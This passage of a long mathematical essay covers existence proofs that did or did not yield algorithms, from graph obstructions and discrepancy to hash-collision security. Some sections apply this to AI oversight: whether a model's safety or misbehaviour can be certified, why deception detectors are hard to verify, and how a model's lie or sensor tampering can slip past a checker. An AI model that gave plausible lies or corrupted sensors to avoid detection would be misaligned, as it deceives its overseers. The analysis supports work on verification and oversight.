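2. Otherwise, act as if the list were complete, and use the answers it gives in a self-reduction to build a vertex cover. If the result passes the check, answer "yes".
3. If it fails, the list must be missing something. Go through all graphs in order of size, testing each by brute force, until another obstruction turns up. Add it to the list and return to step 1.

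Let k be 1, and suppose the list contains only the triangle. The input is a path of four vertices, which has no triangle as a minor, so the program tries to build a cover. It deletes each vertex in turn and checks whether the remaining graph has no edges, and so needs no vertices to cover it. Every deletion leaves at least one edge, so the attempt fails. The program then searches for another obstruction and finds the graph made of two separate edges. Deleting the path's middle edge produces this graph, so the path contains it and the answer is "no".

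Both answers are always correct, because the program has verified either a cover or an obstruction. Only the running time depends on the finiteness theorem, which guarantees that step 3 adds a limited number of obstructions, however large the inputs become. The search for them therefore takes a fixed amount of time. Langston gives a total time proportional to n² log n for vertex covers. In general, though, nobody can calculate the constant without knowing the obstructions.

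The list eventually stops growing, but we can't tell that it has by watching the program. For k = 1, a short separate argument shows that the only obstructions are the triangle and the graph of two disjoint edges.

Fellows and Langston proved another theorem by adding Levin's idea of running all programs. The resulting program finds solutions as fast as any algorithm can, up to a constant factor. Its users have the code and can check its results, but they may never learn whether its running time grows like n² or like n⁹. Langston calls this result "illuminating and entertaining, but wildly impractical and unimplementable".

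According to Langston, the first method covers the vast majority of the problems they studied, and it seems to fail only on problems not otherwise known to be decidable. Knotless embedding is one of these, because there is no proven general way to confirm an obstruction in step 3.

### Certifying algorithms

A certifying algorithm outputs a certificate with every answer. For example, given 252 and 198, an extended form of Euclid's algorithm outputs their greatest common divisor, 18, with the numbers 4 and −5 as the certificate. A user can then check that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 must divide the left side of this equation, so it must also divide 18 and can't be larger than 18.

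For yes-or-no questions, a certifying algorithm needs a certificate for each answer. A planarity test can return a drawing without crossings when the answer is "yes", and a copy of K5 or K3,3 inside the graph when it is "no". Users will then accept a wrong answer only if the checker is also faulty in a way that hides the mistake. The checker is usually much simpler than the program, so it is easier to get right. Users don't need to know how the program works or who wrote it.

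Certificates can exist for both answers and still be hard to find. For example, the complete list of N's prime factors certifies either answer to the question of whether N has a divisor greater than 1 and no larger than y. We can check the list by multiplying the factors and testing each for primality, but finding it is the factoring problem. Universal search would still stop on every input, because a certificate always exists.

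### NP and coNP

NP is the class of decision problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a polynomial-time procedure can check, and coNP is the class in which every "no" answer does. Satisfiability is in NP because an assignment that makes the formula true is such a certificate. The obvious evidence that a formula is unsatisfiable is a table of all assignments, which has 2³⁰⁰ rows for a formula with 300 variables.

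A formula can often be shown unsatisfiable without writing out its full truth table. For example, "X and not X and …" is unsatisfiable whatever the dots stand for. Nobody knows whether there is a single proof system, with a fast checker, in which every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof of its unsatisfiability. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that such a system exists if and only if NP = coNP. Most researchers expect that it doesn't.

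The length of a proof also depends on the proof system. One formula states that n + 1 pigeons can occupy n holes without sharing. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that refuting it by resolution, a simple proof method that many automatic solvers use, takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Stronger proof systems have short refutations of the same formula. So failure to find a short proof in one system doesn't show that no short proof exists.

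A proof that NP ≠ coNP would also prove that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems with polynomial-time tests. P versus NP was still open in November 2026, so nobody had proved NP ≠ coNP. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that AI models proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that month, and cites an Oxford researcher's view that the original problem still needs new methods.

Universal search stops on a satisfiable formula when it finds a satisfying assignment, but runs forever on an unsatisfiable one. Chen and Flum prove a theorem of Yuri Gurevich that P = NP exactly when this search runs in polynomial time on satisfiable formulas. A nonconstructive proof of P = NP would therefore show that a program we already have finds solutions efficiently. To recognise unsatisfiable formulas with it, we would also need to know a polynomial bound on its running time for satisfiable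 formulas, so that we could stop the search at that bound and answer "no".

### Certificates of danger and certificates of safety

These theorems are about formulas and graphs, and applying them to AI models is an inference. Suppose that a model performs a fixed number of operations on inputs of limited length, and that a fast checker can recognise misbehaviour from the model's output. "This model misbehaves on some input" is then an NP statement. The input is the certificate, and anyone can confirm it by running the model and the checker. A detector that has to produce such an input raises no false alarms, whether the input came from a careful tester, another AI model or a lucky guess.

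Self-reduction also applies here. Suppose an efficient detector exists that can determine whether any input makes a model misbehave, and that it still works when we fix some of the input's bits. We could check whether any bad input begins with 0, fix the first bit accordingly, and repeat for each remaining bit until we had the whole input. Universal search would therefore find bad inputs in polynomial time, even though nobody had identified the detector. The constant factor would make this useless in practice, but the existence guarantee would be about a program we could write down.

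"This model is safe" means that the model behaves acceptably on every allowed input, which is a coNP statement. No short certificate of safety exists in general unless NP = coNP, because neural networks can compute logical formulas. With 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", a unit that outputs 1 − x computes "not x", and one that outputs x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative, computes "x and y". These two operations are enough to build any formula, so for every formula there is a network of similar size that gives a forbidden output exactly when its input makes the formula true. That network is safe exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so if every safe network had a short certificate of safety, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate of unsatisfiability.

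This describes the worst case. Some safe networks are very easy to certify, such as those in which every connection to the forbidden output has weight zero, and developers may be able to design models that are easier to certify. Training is also unlikely to produce a network that encodes an arbitrary hard formula unless someone plants one. ARC's conjecture that neural networks have explanations relies on a weakened version of NP = coNP, under which evidence for the "safe" answer would exist in many cases but not all.

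A "dangerous" answer can be checked only if the checker can recognise misbehaviour. It can if the forbidden output is a particular string, or code that breaks into a test server. It may not if the output is a plausible lie, or an action that produces good sensor readings by corrupting the sensors. In those cases the input alone is not a certificate, because someone who runs the model on it sees nothing wrong. False alarms are also a problem for universal search, because it stops at the first input the checker flags, even if the model did not misbehave.

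A search that finds no bad inputs is evidence of safety only if we know how long it should have taken. A proof that a detector exists could supply this by limiting the detector's length and running time. If universal search then found nothing within the time those limits imply, we could conclude that the model never misbehaves. But if the limit on length were 200 bits, the search would take about 10⁶⁰ times as long as running the detector itself, so in practice someone would still have to find the detector.

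## Which existence proofs were later turned into working algorithms

A proof that a detector exists does not guarantee that someone will eventually find it. Several famous existence proofs in mathematics led to fast algorithms, some immediately and others after delays of up to sixty years, but others have led to none. Many of these proofs work by counting.

### Adleman's theorem

The counting argument that gave the Miller–Rabin primality test its short list of choices for all n-bit numbers also gives a general theorem. Leonard Adleman proved the first version of this theorem in 1978.

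The theorem concerns randomised algorithms, which read a string of random bits along with the input. Suppose that for each n-bit input, fewer than one in 2ⁿ of the possible random strings lead to a wrong answer. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so a random string fails on fewer than one of them on average, which means at least one string fails on none. With that string built in as advice, the algorithm answers correctly on every n-bit input without randomness.

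Most randomised algorithms can meet the condition on errors. If an algorithm errs one time in three, the majority answer of 13n independent runs is wrong with probability below 2⁻ⁿ. With 26n runs, fewer than one string in 2ⁿ fails on at least one input, so a random string almost certainly works for all of them. But the theorem doesn't identify a string that is certain to work, and the obvious way to check one is to try all 2ⁿ inputs.

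Researchers eventually found a way to test primality without random bits or advice. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) recounts that Gary Miller's deterministic test of 1975 depended on the unproven extended Riemann hypothesis, and that Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena later found one that needs no such assumption.

For randomised algorithms in general, the advice would become unnecessary if someone proved that some problem solvable in exponential time requires exponentially large circuits. A circuit is a fixed network of "and", "or" and "not" gates for one input length. A counting argument shows that nearly all functions of n bits require circuits this large. But Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023) note in *Polynomial-Time Pseudodeterministic Construction of Primes* that nobody had proved that any problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits that grow even slightly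 faster than n.

### Replacing coin flips with calculated choices

The method of conditional probabilities turns some counting proofs into algorithms almost mechanically. Suppose we want to colour the vertices of a graph black or white so that at least half of the edges join different colours. If we colour the vertices at random, each edge has a one-in-two chance of joining different colours. The average number of such edges is therefore half the total, so some colouring must have at least that many.

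An algorithm can find a two-colouring in which at least half the edges are mixed, meaning their ends have different colours. It colours the vertices one at a time, giving each vertex whichever colour is less common among its coloured neighbours. This choice never lowers the average number of mixed edges that would result if coin flips decided all the remaining vertices. In that average, an edge with both ends coloured counts as 1 if it is mixed and 0 if it is not, and any other edge counts as ½. The average therefore starts at half the total number of edges. Once every vertex has a colour, it equals the actual number of mixed edges, which must be at least half the total.

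The method works only if we can quickly calculate the average, or a good enough bound on it. For Adleman's advice string, the average is a sum over 2ⁿ inputs, and nobody knows a general shortcut for calculating it.

### Error-correcting codes, 1948 to 2008

A code turns a message into a longer string of bits, called a codeword, so that the receiver can recover the message even if noise changes some bits. In 1948 Claude Shannon determined the highest rate at which reliable communication is possible. If noise flips 11% of bits at random, for example, the limit is about half a bit of message per transmitted bit. To show that codes can approach the limit, he picked codewords at random and proved that the average error over all such codes is tiny, so at least one code must have an error that small.

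Nearly all random codes are good, so a good code is easy to find but hard to decode. A random code with 1,000-bit codewords and a rate of 0.49 has 2⁴⁹⁰ codewords, and a decoder with no structure to exploit would have to compare the received string with each one. By the 1990s engineers had practical codes that came close to Shannon's limit in tests, but for most of them there was no proof that they could reach it.

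*Channel polarization* (Arıkan, 2008) constructs codes that provably reach the highest rate possible for a sender who uses 0 and 1 equally often. Encoding and decoding take about N log N steps for codewords of N bits. For example, to send bits a and b over a channel that loses each bit with probability ½, the sender transmits a + b (with 1 + 1 = 0) and then b. The receiver can recover a only if both transmissions arrive, which has probability ¼. Once the receiver knows a, either transmission is enough to recover b, so the probability for b is ¾. This turns two equal channels into a worse one and a better one, with the same average probability of recovering a bit.

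Repeating the step gives four channels with success probabilities of 1/16, 7/16, 9/16 and 15/16. After many rounds, almost every channel is either nearly useless or nearly perfect. *Polarization for arbitrary discrete memoryless channels* (2009) explains that the total information stays the same at each step, so the share of nearly perfect channels approaches the limit, which is one half here. The sender puts the message on those channels and sends bits agreed in advance on the rest. Arıkan's codes are highly structured, unlike the random ones in Shannon's proof.

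### Spencer's theorem, 1985 to 2010

Suppose n people sit on n committees, which may overlap in any way, and we want to split the people into two teams so that every committee is divided nearly evenly. The discrepancy of a split is the largest difference between the two teams' numbers on any committee. *Discrepancy Minimization via Regularization* (2022) notes that assigning people by coin flips gives a discrepancy of order √(n log n). In 1985 Joel Spencer proved that there is always a split with discrepancy at most 6√n. This bound is smaller than the √(2n ln 2n) guaranteed by the standard counting argument only when n exceeds about 33 million.

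Spencer used the pigeonhole principle. For each of the 2ⁿ divisions, he recorded every committee's imbalance, coarsely rounded. There are so many more divisions than possible records that two very different divisions must share a record. He then assigned only the people whom those two divisions place on different teams, putting them where the first division does. These people nearly balance on every committee, because their imbalance is half the difference between the committee's imbalances under the two divisions, which are nearly equal. He repeated the argument for the remaining people.

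This argument doesn't help anyone find the two divisions. *Constructive Algorithms for Discrepancy Minimization* (2010) quotes Spencer's view that the difficulties "lie, I feel, in the use of the Pigeonhole Principle". According to *A spectral bound on hypergraph discrepancy* (2019), Noga Alon and Spencer suggested that no efficient algorithm was possible. Nikhil Bansal found one in 2010. It repeatedly solves an optimisation problem, and his analysis used Spencer's theorem to guarantee that a solution exists, so the first algorithm relied on the existence proof.

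Lovett and Meka (2012) removed that dependence in *Constructive Discrepancy Minimization by Walking on The Edges*. Their algorithm starts every person at 0, halfway between team −1 and team +1, and moves everyone by small random steps. It fixes anyone who reaches −1 or +1. Once a committee's imbalance reaches a set limit, the algorithm takes only steps that leave that imbalance unchanged. Few committees reach the limit early, so the algorithm usually has enough freedom left to fix a large share of the people. It then repeats the process with the others.

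### The Lovász local lemma, 1975 to 2009

Nearly all random codes are good. The local lemma, which Paul Erdős and László Lovász published in 1975, applies even when suitable objects are too rare to find by random sampling. Suppose each of many possible defects has probability at most p and depends on at most d of the others. If e·p·(d + 1) is at most 1, where e is about 2.718, some object has no defects.

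For example, a logical formula might consist of clauses that each involve ten variables and fail for just one of their 1,024 settings. If no clause shares variables with more than 375 others, the lemma shows that some assignment satisfies the whole formula, however many clauses there are. With a million clauses, the chance that a random assignment satisfies it can be as low as about 10⁻⁴²⁴.

József Beck gave an algorithm in 1991 for cases with much less overlap between the defects, and others gradually relaxed his conditions. Robin Moser removed nearly all of them in *A constructive proof of the Lovasz Local Lemma* (2008) and its sequel. Moser and Tardos (2009), in *A constructive proof of the general Lovász Local Lemma*, then covered almost every known application. For formulas, their procedure is very short:

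1. Set all the variables at random.
2. If some clause fails, choose new random values for its variables only.
3. Repeat step 2 until no clause fails.

The expected number of redraws before the loop ends is at most the number of clauses divided by d, or about 2,700 for a million clauses when d is 375, even though a new value can break neighbouring clauses.

Moser explained why such a loop ends, for a version that repairs a clause's neighbours before moving on. Each redraw uses ten random bits. Because a clause fails for only one setting of its variables, one can work backwards from the final assignment and the list of redrawn clauses to recover all the random bits. Most entries in the list are neighbours of a recent entry, and if clauses have few enough neighbours, recording such an entry takes fewer than ten bits. A long run would therefore compress random bits into a shorter description,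 which is almost never possible.

The procedure itself could have occurred to anyone in 1975. What was missing for 34 years was a proof that it works.

### The Kadison–Singer partition, 2013 to 2026

In 1959 Richard Kadison and Isadore Singer asked a question about operator algebras that Nik Weaver later reduced to one about vectors. Suppose the squared components of some vectors in any direction add up to 1, and each vector has squared length at most δ. The question is whether the vectors can be divided into two groups so that each group's total is close to ½ in every direction. Adam Marcus, Daniel Spielman and Nikhil Srivastava proved in 2013 that some division keeps both totals at or below ½(1 + √(2δ))². Because the two totals add up to 1, both lie between 0.486 and 0.514 when δ is 0.0001.

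Their proof considers the vectors one at a time, much like the method of conditional probabilities, but it tracks the largest root of a polynomial, which nobody knows how to calculate efficiently. *Is the Algorithmic Kadison-Singer Problem Hard?* (Jourdan, Macgregor and Sun, 2022) gives a method that is reasonably fast only when the vectors have few dimensions. *Efficient Algorithms for Partitioning Circulant Graphs with Optimal Spectral Approximation* (Gavva and Zhang, September 2025) describes a polynomial-time method as still an open question, even for special classes of graphs.

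A year later, three groups independently published polynomial-time algorithms: Ezeunala and Jiang (2026) in *Kadison-Singer in Deterministic Polynomial Time*, Kathuria (2026) in *A Walk From Free Probability to Matrix Discrepancy II*, and Zhao Song and Song Yue.

In Ezeunala and Jiang's algorithm, each vector has a number that starts at 0 and moves in steps until it reaches −1 or 1, which decides the vector's group. A potential function guides the steps. It is at least as large as the current imbalance and includes a reserve for each undecided vector, which the algorithm can use when it assigns that vector to a group. Ezeunala and Jiang prove that in any unfinished state, either assigning one vector or taking a suitable random step will lower the potential. If such a random step exists, one of a short list of simple moves also lowers the potential, so the algorithm tries every move on the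 list and keeps the best, without ever computing the random step. Proving that the step exists is enough here because the algorithm can measure the result of each move.

The totals end up within 6.5√δ of ½, or between 0.435 and 0.565 when δ is 0.0001. In *Kadison-Singer partitions and Bilu-Linial graph signings in polynomial time*, Jadbabaie, Saberi and Sra (2026) reduced the constant from 6.5 to 1.69, which narrows the range to between 0.483 and 0.517 and nearly matches the 2013 bound. They also gave a randomised algorithm for a related existence theorem about assigning plus and minus signs to the edges of a graph. For graphs whose vertices form two groups, with edges only between the groups, the algorithm achieves the full bound of the existence proof.

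A given collection may have a much better division than the theorem promises, and finding that one can be hard. A division's imbalance is the largest difference between the two groups' totals. *Hardness of algorithmic Kadison-Singer problem from approximate hypergraph colouring* (Vagnozzi, 2026) shows that, for values of c arbitrarily close to 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish collections with a perfectly even division from collections in which every division has an imbalance of at least c√δ. An efficient method for telling them apart would therefore make every problem in NP efficiently solvable. Every collection has a division with an imbalance of at most about 2.18√δ, and Song and Yue's algorithm reaches 3.34√δ.

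An AI system found one of these algorithms. Ezeunala and Jiang state that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 found their proof. They gave the model notes from their own earlier attempts and from other projects, a high-level plan, and several rounds of guidance. They then polished the result.

The matrix version of Spencer's theorem states that for any n symmetric n-by-n matrices of norm at most 1, some choice of plus and minus signs gives a sum whose norm is at most a constant times √n. Emrullah Akbas and Suvrit Sra proved it in 2026 by a method that immediately yielded an algorithm as well. Kathuria (2026), in *A Walk From Free Probability to Matrix Discrepancy I*, reached the same result by constructing the signs directly. Bansal and Kook (2026), in *A Simpler Proof of the Matrix Spencer Theorem*, then gave a shorter existence proof, which they obtained over several iterations with GPT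 6.

### Canonical primes

About one in 700 numbers of 1,000 bits is prime, so a program that tests random ones soon finds a prime, but a different one on each run. The fastest proven method without randomness takes about 2^(n/2) steps to produce an n-bit prime. In 2011, Eran Gat and Shafi Goldwasser asked for a fast randomised algorithm that outputs the same "canonical" prime on almost every run.

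Chen and colleagues found an algorithm that, for infinitely many lengths n, outputs the canonical prime with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. At other lengths it may report failure, but it almost never outputs anything else. The theorem does not identify the lengths at which the algorithm succeeds, and rewriting the code of its primality test can change the canonical prime. In 2023 it was still not known whether any algorithm much faster than exponential time could do this for every length.

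The proof begins with a brute-force search for the first n-bit prime. By a theorem, either a fast randomised algorithm can compute the result of the search, which then serves as the canonical prime, or the difficulty of the search gives a way to generate a list of much longer numbers, at least one of them prime. Searching that list is faster, relative to the length of the prime it produces, than the original search. The proof then applies the theorem to the new search and repeats the process. After about log n rounds, the numbers are so long that the search counts as fast, so a fast method must have appeared in some round, but the proof doesn't show which one.

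### Predictors that nobody can prove to be powerful

Sometimes a theorem shows that we can never prove we have found the object. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) gives an example. A predictor reads the beginning of an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next bit. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it.

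For every n, some predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. The predictor has a number h built in, which is how many programs of at most n bits print forever. To guess bit k + 1, it runs all programs of at most n bits side by side until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then picks one of those h programs whose first k bits match the sequence so far and copies its next bit. For large enough k, only the programs that print forever reach k + 1 bits, and the first k bits are enough to tell their sequences apart. This predictor is only slightly more than n bits long, but h has to be supplied to it.

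A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n can't be much shorter than n bits. Given any predictor, we can write a program that runs it and always prints the opposite of its guess. The predictor is wrong about every bit of that sequence, yet the sequence's complexity exceeds the predictor's length by at most a constant. So no algorithm can compute h from n, because a predictor with that algorithm built in could learn all these sequences and be only about log n bits long.

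Given a consistent formal system for mathematics, a program can search through all its proofs until it finds one showing that some particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, and then print that predictor. The program is short because it consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about log n bits. If the program found such a proof, it would be a short description of the predictor, which is impossible because a predictor this capable has no short description. Therefore, for large n, the system contains no such proof for any predictor. Legg estimates that this happens from an n of around 1,000.

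Someone could still find such a predictor, by luck or experiment, without being able to prove that it is one. The theorem also depends on sequences that take an enormous time to compute. A single small predictor learns every sequence whose first n bits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to print, for all large n, so the theorem does not rule out predicting data that ordinary processes generate.

### What the record predicts

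| Existence theorem | Proved | Efficient method | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes that reach Shannon's limit | 1948 | 2008 | 60 |
| Lovász local lemma | 1975 | 2009 | 34 |
| Spencer's theorem | 1985 | 2010 | 25 |
| Kadison–Singer partition | 2013 | 2026 | 13 |
| Matrix version of Spencer's theorem | 2026 | 2026 | 0 |

These cases show that an algorithm can follow an existence proof even when experts think that impossible, but they don't show how often this happens. Mathematicians retell the successes, and nobody counts the existence proofs that never led to an algorithm. Researchers also worked hard on these problems because many people wanted the answers. The delay between proof and algorithm appears to have shrunk partly because a theorem from 2013 can't yet have had a delay of sixty years.

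AI may shorten the wait for future algorithms, but the evidence from September 2026 is suggestive but limited. Ezeunala and Jiang supplied much of the material for their proof, and Song and Yue independently used the same potential function, so the problem may already have been close to being solved.

In the successful cases, a computer can quickly check how good a proposed solution is, whether it is a division of people or vectors or an assignment of values to variables. Researchers could therefore test ideas before they could prove anything, and Claude's algorithm checks its own progress at every step. Adleman's advice strings and Legg's predictors have no such check, and neither has become available in general. Linkless embedding is an intermediate case, in which mathematicians guessed the list of seven forbidden graphs and then needed a long proof that it was complete.

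A deception detector is more like an advice string than a division of vectors, because its users can't confirm that it is right about every output and often can't confirm that it is right about even one. Past successes are therefore weak evidence that proving such a detector exists would soon lead to finding one.

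## Attacks on hash functions that exist but that nobody can write down

Cryptographers rely on systems that a short, fast program could break, because nobody knows the program. The usual example is a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short, fixed-length string that serves as a fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used standard, outputs 256 bits. Two documents with the same fingerprint are called a collision. Digital signature systems normally sign a document's fingerprint instead of the whole document, so a fraudster who had a harmless contract and a ruinous one with the same fingerprint could get a signature on the first and attach it to the second.

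SHA-256 has collisions, meaning pairs of different inputs with the same output, because there are 2²⁵⁷ strings of 257 bits and only 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. A program that prints two colliding 257-bit strings needs to store only 514 bits for them and finishes almost at once, but nobody has published such a pair. A generic search hashes many inputs and compares the results. Among k inputs there are about k²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so a match becomes likely when k reaches about 2¹²⁸. At a billion billion hashes per second, that would take about ten trillion years.

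### Defining what nobody knows

We can't call a hash function secure on the grounds that no efficient algorithm outputs a collision, because such an algorithm always exists. According to *A footnote on collision-resistance*, people who call a hash function collision-resistant mean that "no human being knows the algorithm, at least so far as we know", which is hard to express mathematically.

Theorists usually avoid the problem by defining a family of hash functions, one for each value of a public key. The attacker's program has to find a collision for a key drawn at random. A program with one collision built in fails for nearly every key, and a table with an entry for each of 2²⁵⁶ keys would be far too large. Each function has its own fast attack, but there may be no single fast attack that works for all of them. Statements (a) and (b) about detectors differ in the same way, with models in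 place of hash functions.

In *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, Rogaway (2007) objects that this definition doesn't describe the hash functions people use. The US standards agency NIST never said it drew the older standard SHA-1 at random from a family, and SHA-1's constants don't look random. Cryptanalysts also have the simpler goal of publishing a collision for the one function NIST specified.

Rogaway's solution is to leave collision resistance undefined and to change the theorems that depend on it. A conventional theorem has the form "if an efficient attack on the signature system exists, then an efficient program for finding collisions exists". For a single hash function this is true but worthless, because the second program exists anyway. Rogaway asks for an explicit reduction, a procedure written out in the proof that converts any attack someone has into a collision that they then have.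 For a system that signs fingerprints, it works roughly as follows:

1. Run the forger. Whenever it requests a signature on a message, hash the message, sign the hash, and keep a record of both.
2. The forger eventually outputs a new message with a valid signature. Hash the new message.
3. If the hash is already on record for a different message, those two messages are a collision.
4. If the hash is new, the forger has signed something that nobody signed for it, so it has broken the underlying method for signing short strings.

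If the forger succeeds half the time, the probabilities of outcomes 3 and 4 add up to at least one half. The procedure runs the forger without using any knowledge of its internals, so it works equally well if the forger is a sealed device or a human brain. So if nobody can find collisions or break the underlying method, nobody can forge signatures. Rogaway points out that such a guarantee holds for as long as people don't know how to do either. If people need a hundred years to learn to factor huge numbers, a signature system with an explicit reduction to factoring is safe for those hundred years.

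The word "explicit" is essential because a theorem stating only that some procedure exists that turns forgers into collisions would be true even for a useless signature system. One such procedure ignores the forger and prints a built-in collision. Bernstein and Lange (2013) complain in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* that Rogaway never defines "explicitly given". They note that requiring the procedure to appear word for word in the proof would be too strict, because it would rule out a classic proof that generates a series of attacks, one for each query the attacker makes. In practice a reader can usually tell whether a proof contains a procedure, so the missing definition seems to be more a gap in the formalism than a danger to users.

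### Security levels that count attacks nobody can find

Collisions are an extreme case, because the unknown attack is just a pair of strings. Researchers later found the same difficulty in how cryptographers state the strength of ciphers and public-key systems. By the usual definition, a system has a security level of 2¹²⁸ if no algorithm that takes at most 2¹²⁸ steps is likely to break it. The definition covers all algorithms, including any that nobody could ever find.

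The dispute began in February 2012 over a proof by Mihir Bellare about HMAC, a standard way to authenticate messages with a secret key and a hash function. Bellare had shown that if a fast attack on a close relative of HMAC exists, so does a fast attack on the function inside it. As in Adleman's theorem, the argument fixes a good choice of random bits without giving a quick way to find it. People might therefore learn to break the whole system long before they could break the function inside it. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes called this a "fundamental flaw". *The HMAC brawl* (Bernstein, 2012) quotes Yehuda Lindell's reply that "there is actually no error", because the proof is correct in the non-uniform model, where an algorithm may have any advice built in.

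Lindell was right about the theorem, but that doesn't settle how much it assures users. Koblitz and Menezes showed that for any function with a 128-bit key there should be a fast algorithm, which nobody will ever find, that tells its outputs from random ones with an advantage of about 2⁻⁶⁴. That advantage is tiny but far larger than Bellare had assumed possible, so one of the assumptions that gave the theorem its practical meaning was false. In *Another look at non-uniformity* (2013), they argue that the non-uniform model is "unnatural and undesirable" for proofs meant to guide practice. They also observe that proofs like Bellare's are very rare, and that nearly all the others work without built-in advice.

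Bernstein and Lange found much larger discrepancies. One example is P-256, a widely used standard for public-key cryptography. It consists of about 2²⁵⁶ points and a rule for adding them. The secret key is a number k, and the public key Q is a fixed point P added to itself k times. The best ordinary way to recover k from Q takes about 2¹²⁸ additions.

Their attack uses long walks from point to point. Each step depends only on the current point, so two walks that meet stay together from then on. The program has a built-in table of the endpoints of about 2⁸⁵ walks, each starting from a known multiple of P. Together these walks pass through about 2¹⁷⁰ points, or one point in 2⁸⁶, so a new walk from Q has a good chance of joining one of them within about 2⁸⁶ steps. It then ends at a point in the table, and simple arithmetic gives k.

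By the usual definition, the security level of P-256 is therefore about 2⁸⁶ instead of 2¹²⁸. But computing the table takes about 2¹⁷⁰ additions, four trillion times as many as the ordinary attack. Even if the table were used to break a trillion keys, computing it would take about 2¹³⁰ additions per key, more than breaking each key separately. Bernstein and Lange conclude that users of P-256 have nothing to worry about and that the definition is wrong.

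Bernstein and Lange argue that counting such attacks can lead people to choose the weaker of two systems, rather than just making them more careful, because it underestimates security by different amounts for different systems. For RSA-3072, another public-key system, the level falls only from 2¹²⁸ to about 2¹²⁵. They also describe a family of elliptic curves for which a published attack takes 2⁹¹ steps, well below the 2¹⁰⁴ expected. A slightly larger family avoids this attack, and any expert would switch to it. But both families have unfindable attacks of about 2⁷⁰ steps, so by the usual definition the switch gains almost nothing.

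Bernstein and Lange recommend two changes. The first is to measure an attack by the hardware that stores its tables as well as by its running time, which removes most of the benefit of precomputation. The second is to consider only attacks that a small program could print with a feasible amount of computation. This rules out the P-256 table but not a collision in SHA-256, because two short strings fit easily into a small program. They think their definition makes sense only for hash functions with outputs of perhaps a megabyte, so Rogaway's approach is still needed for the hash functions in use.

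### The parity argument

Cryptographers rely on SHA-256 even though a fast attack on it exists, because nobody knows what the attack is. This suggests that proving that a deception detector exists shouldn't count in favour of an AI model if nobody has found the detector.

The conclusion is right, but the two cases differ. Ignoring an unknown attack is optimistic, because someone may find it tomorrow or may already have it in secret, whereas the worst result of ignoring an unknown detector is that we trust a safe model too little, which is a cautious mistake. A hash function is also in danger if anyone has the attack, while a detector protects people only if the model's testers have it and run it. So the case against counting unknown detectors would hold even if cryptographers were wrong to ignore unknown attacks.

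Someone could object that the comparison uses an unusually uninformative existence claim. Every hash function with more inputs than outputs has a collision, however well it is designed, so we learn nothing about SHA-256 from the fact that a collision-printing program exists. Similarly, for any single model, one of two constant programs is always a perfect detector. A proof that one small, fast detector works for thousands of models would be far more informative.

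This objection is partly right. Such a proof would be a good reason to look for the detector and fund the search, and it would refute the claim that no efficient test is possible. But we still wouldn't know whether a given model is deceptive, since nobody would have run the detector on it. Bernstein and Lange's standard adds a useful middle category: detectors that a small program could find with a feasible amount of computation. Such a detector is much more useful than one that merely exists, provided that someone runs the search.

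Confidence in SHA-256 comes mostly from years of failed attacks by skilled people who had strong reasons to succeed. If those failures are evidence that an attack will stay out of reach, then a long, serious and unsuccessful search for a detector is evidence that the detector will stay out of reach too, even if a theorem guarantees that it exists.

### How ignorance ended for some lattice systems in 2026

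Failed attacks are evidence about the people and machines that tried, up to the date they stopped. Rogaway says that his approach doesn't help in recognising hash functions whose collisions people will never find, and he mentions successful attacks on MD5, SHA-1 and several related functions. Those functions had collisions from the day they were designed, but people only later learned how to find them.

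AI models have begun to speed up the discovery of attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature system meant to resist quantum computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview developed and verified the result in about 60 hours. The attack reduced the estimated work to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps for HAWK-256, the smallest version, a factor of about 67 million. For HAWK-512, it reduced the work from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ steps, which is still impractical.

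HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review, according to qtonicquantum, an industry newsletter. Its designers withdrew it 17 hours after the public announcement, though Anthropic had told them about the attack in June. The attack was within reach for all four years in the sense that an affordable search could find it, so by Bernstein and Lange's standard HAWK was never as strong as it seemed. In 2013 they had considered that people might build machines that find attacks no human would find directly, and they answered that a definition of security should count the resources used by the whole chain, from the people to the machine to the attack.

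In November 2026 an AI model also found results about lattice problems, the mathematics behind several systems designed to resist quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, describes the main result as a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. A quasi-polynomial running time, such as n raised to the power log n for an input of length n, grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential. Before November, cryptographers believed that the difficulty for a quantum computer grew much faster.

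The standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices of this kind, but the new algorithm doesn't break them. At the sizes in use, it needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. CIRG calls its scale "galactic", the word graph theorists use for the general minor tests. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company sees no real-world risk to current security.

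The lattice algorithm is now known but still not usable. Cryptographers took it seriously anyway. CIRG expects improvements soon, though it is not yet clear whether they will make real systems easier to break. It advises users to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support, and combine systems that rest on different mathematics. It also urges NIST to standardise more alternatives. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence in their favour.

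This response fits the parity argument well. Experts prepared for better attacks after seeing one that nobody could run, but they did not declare the standards broken. A detector that researchers have written down but can't feasibly run should likewise count as a reason for further work, not as a test that a model has passed.

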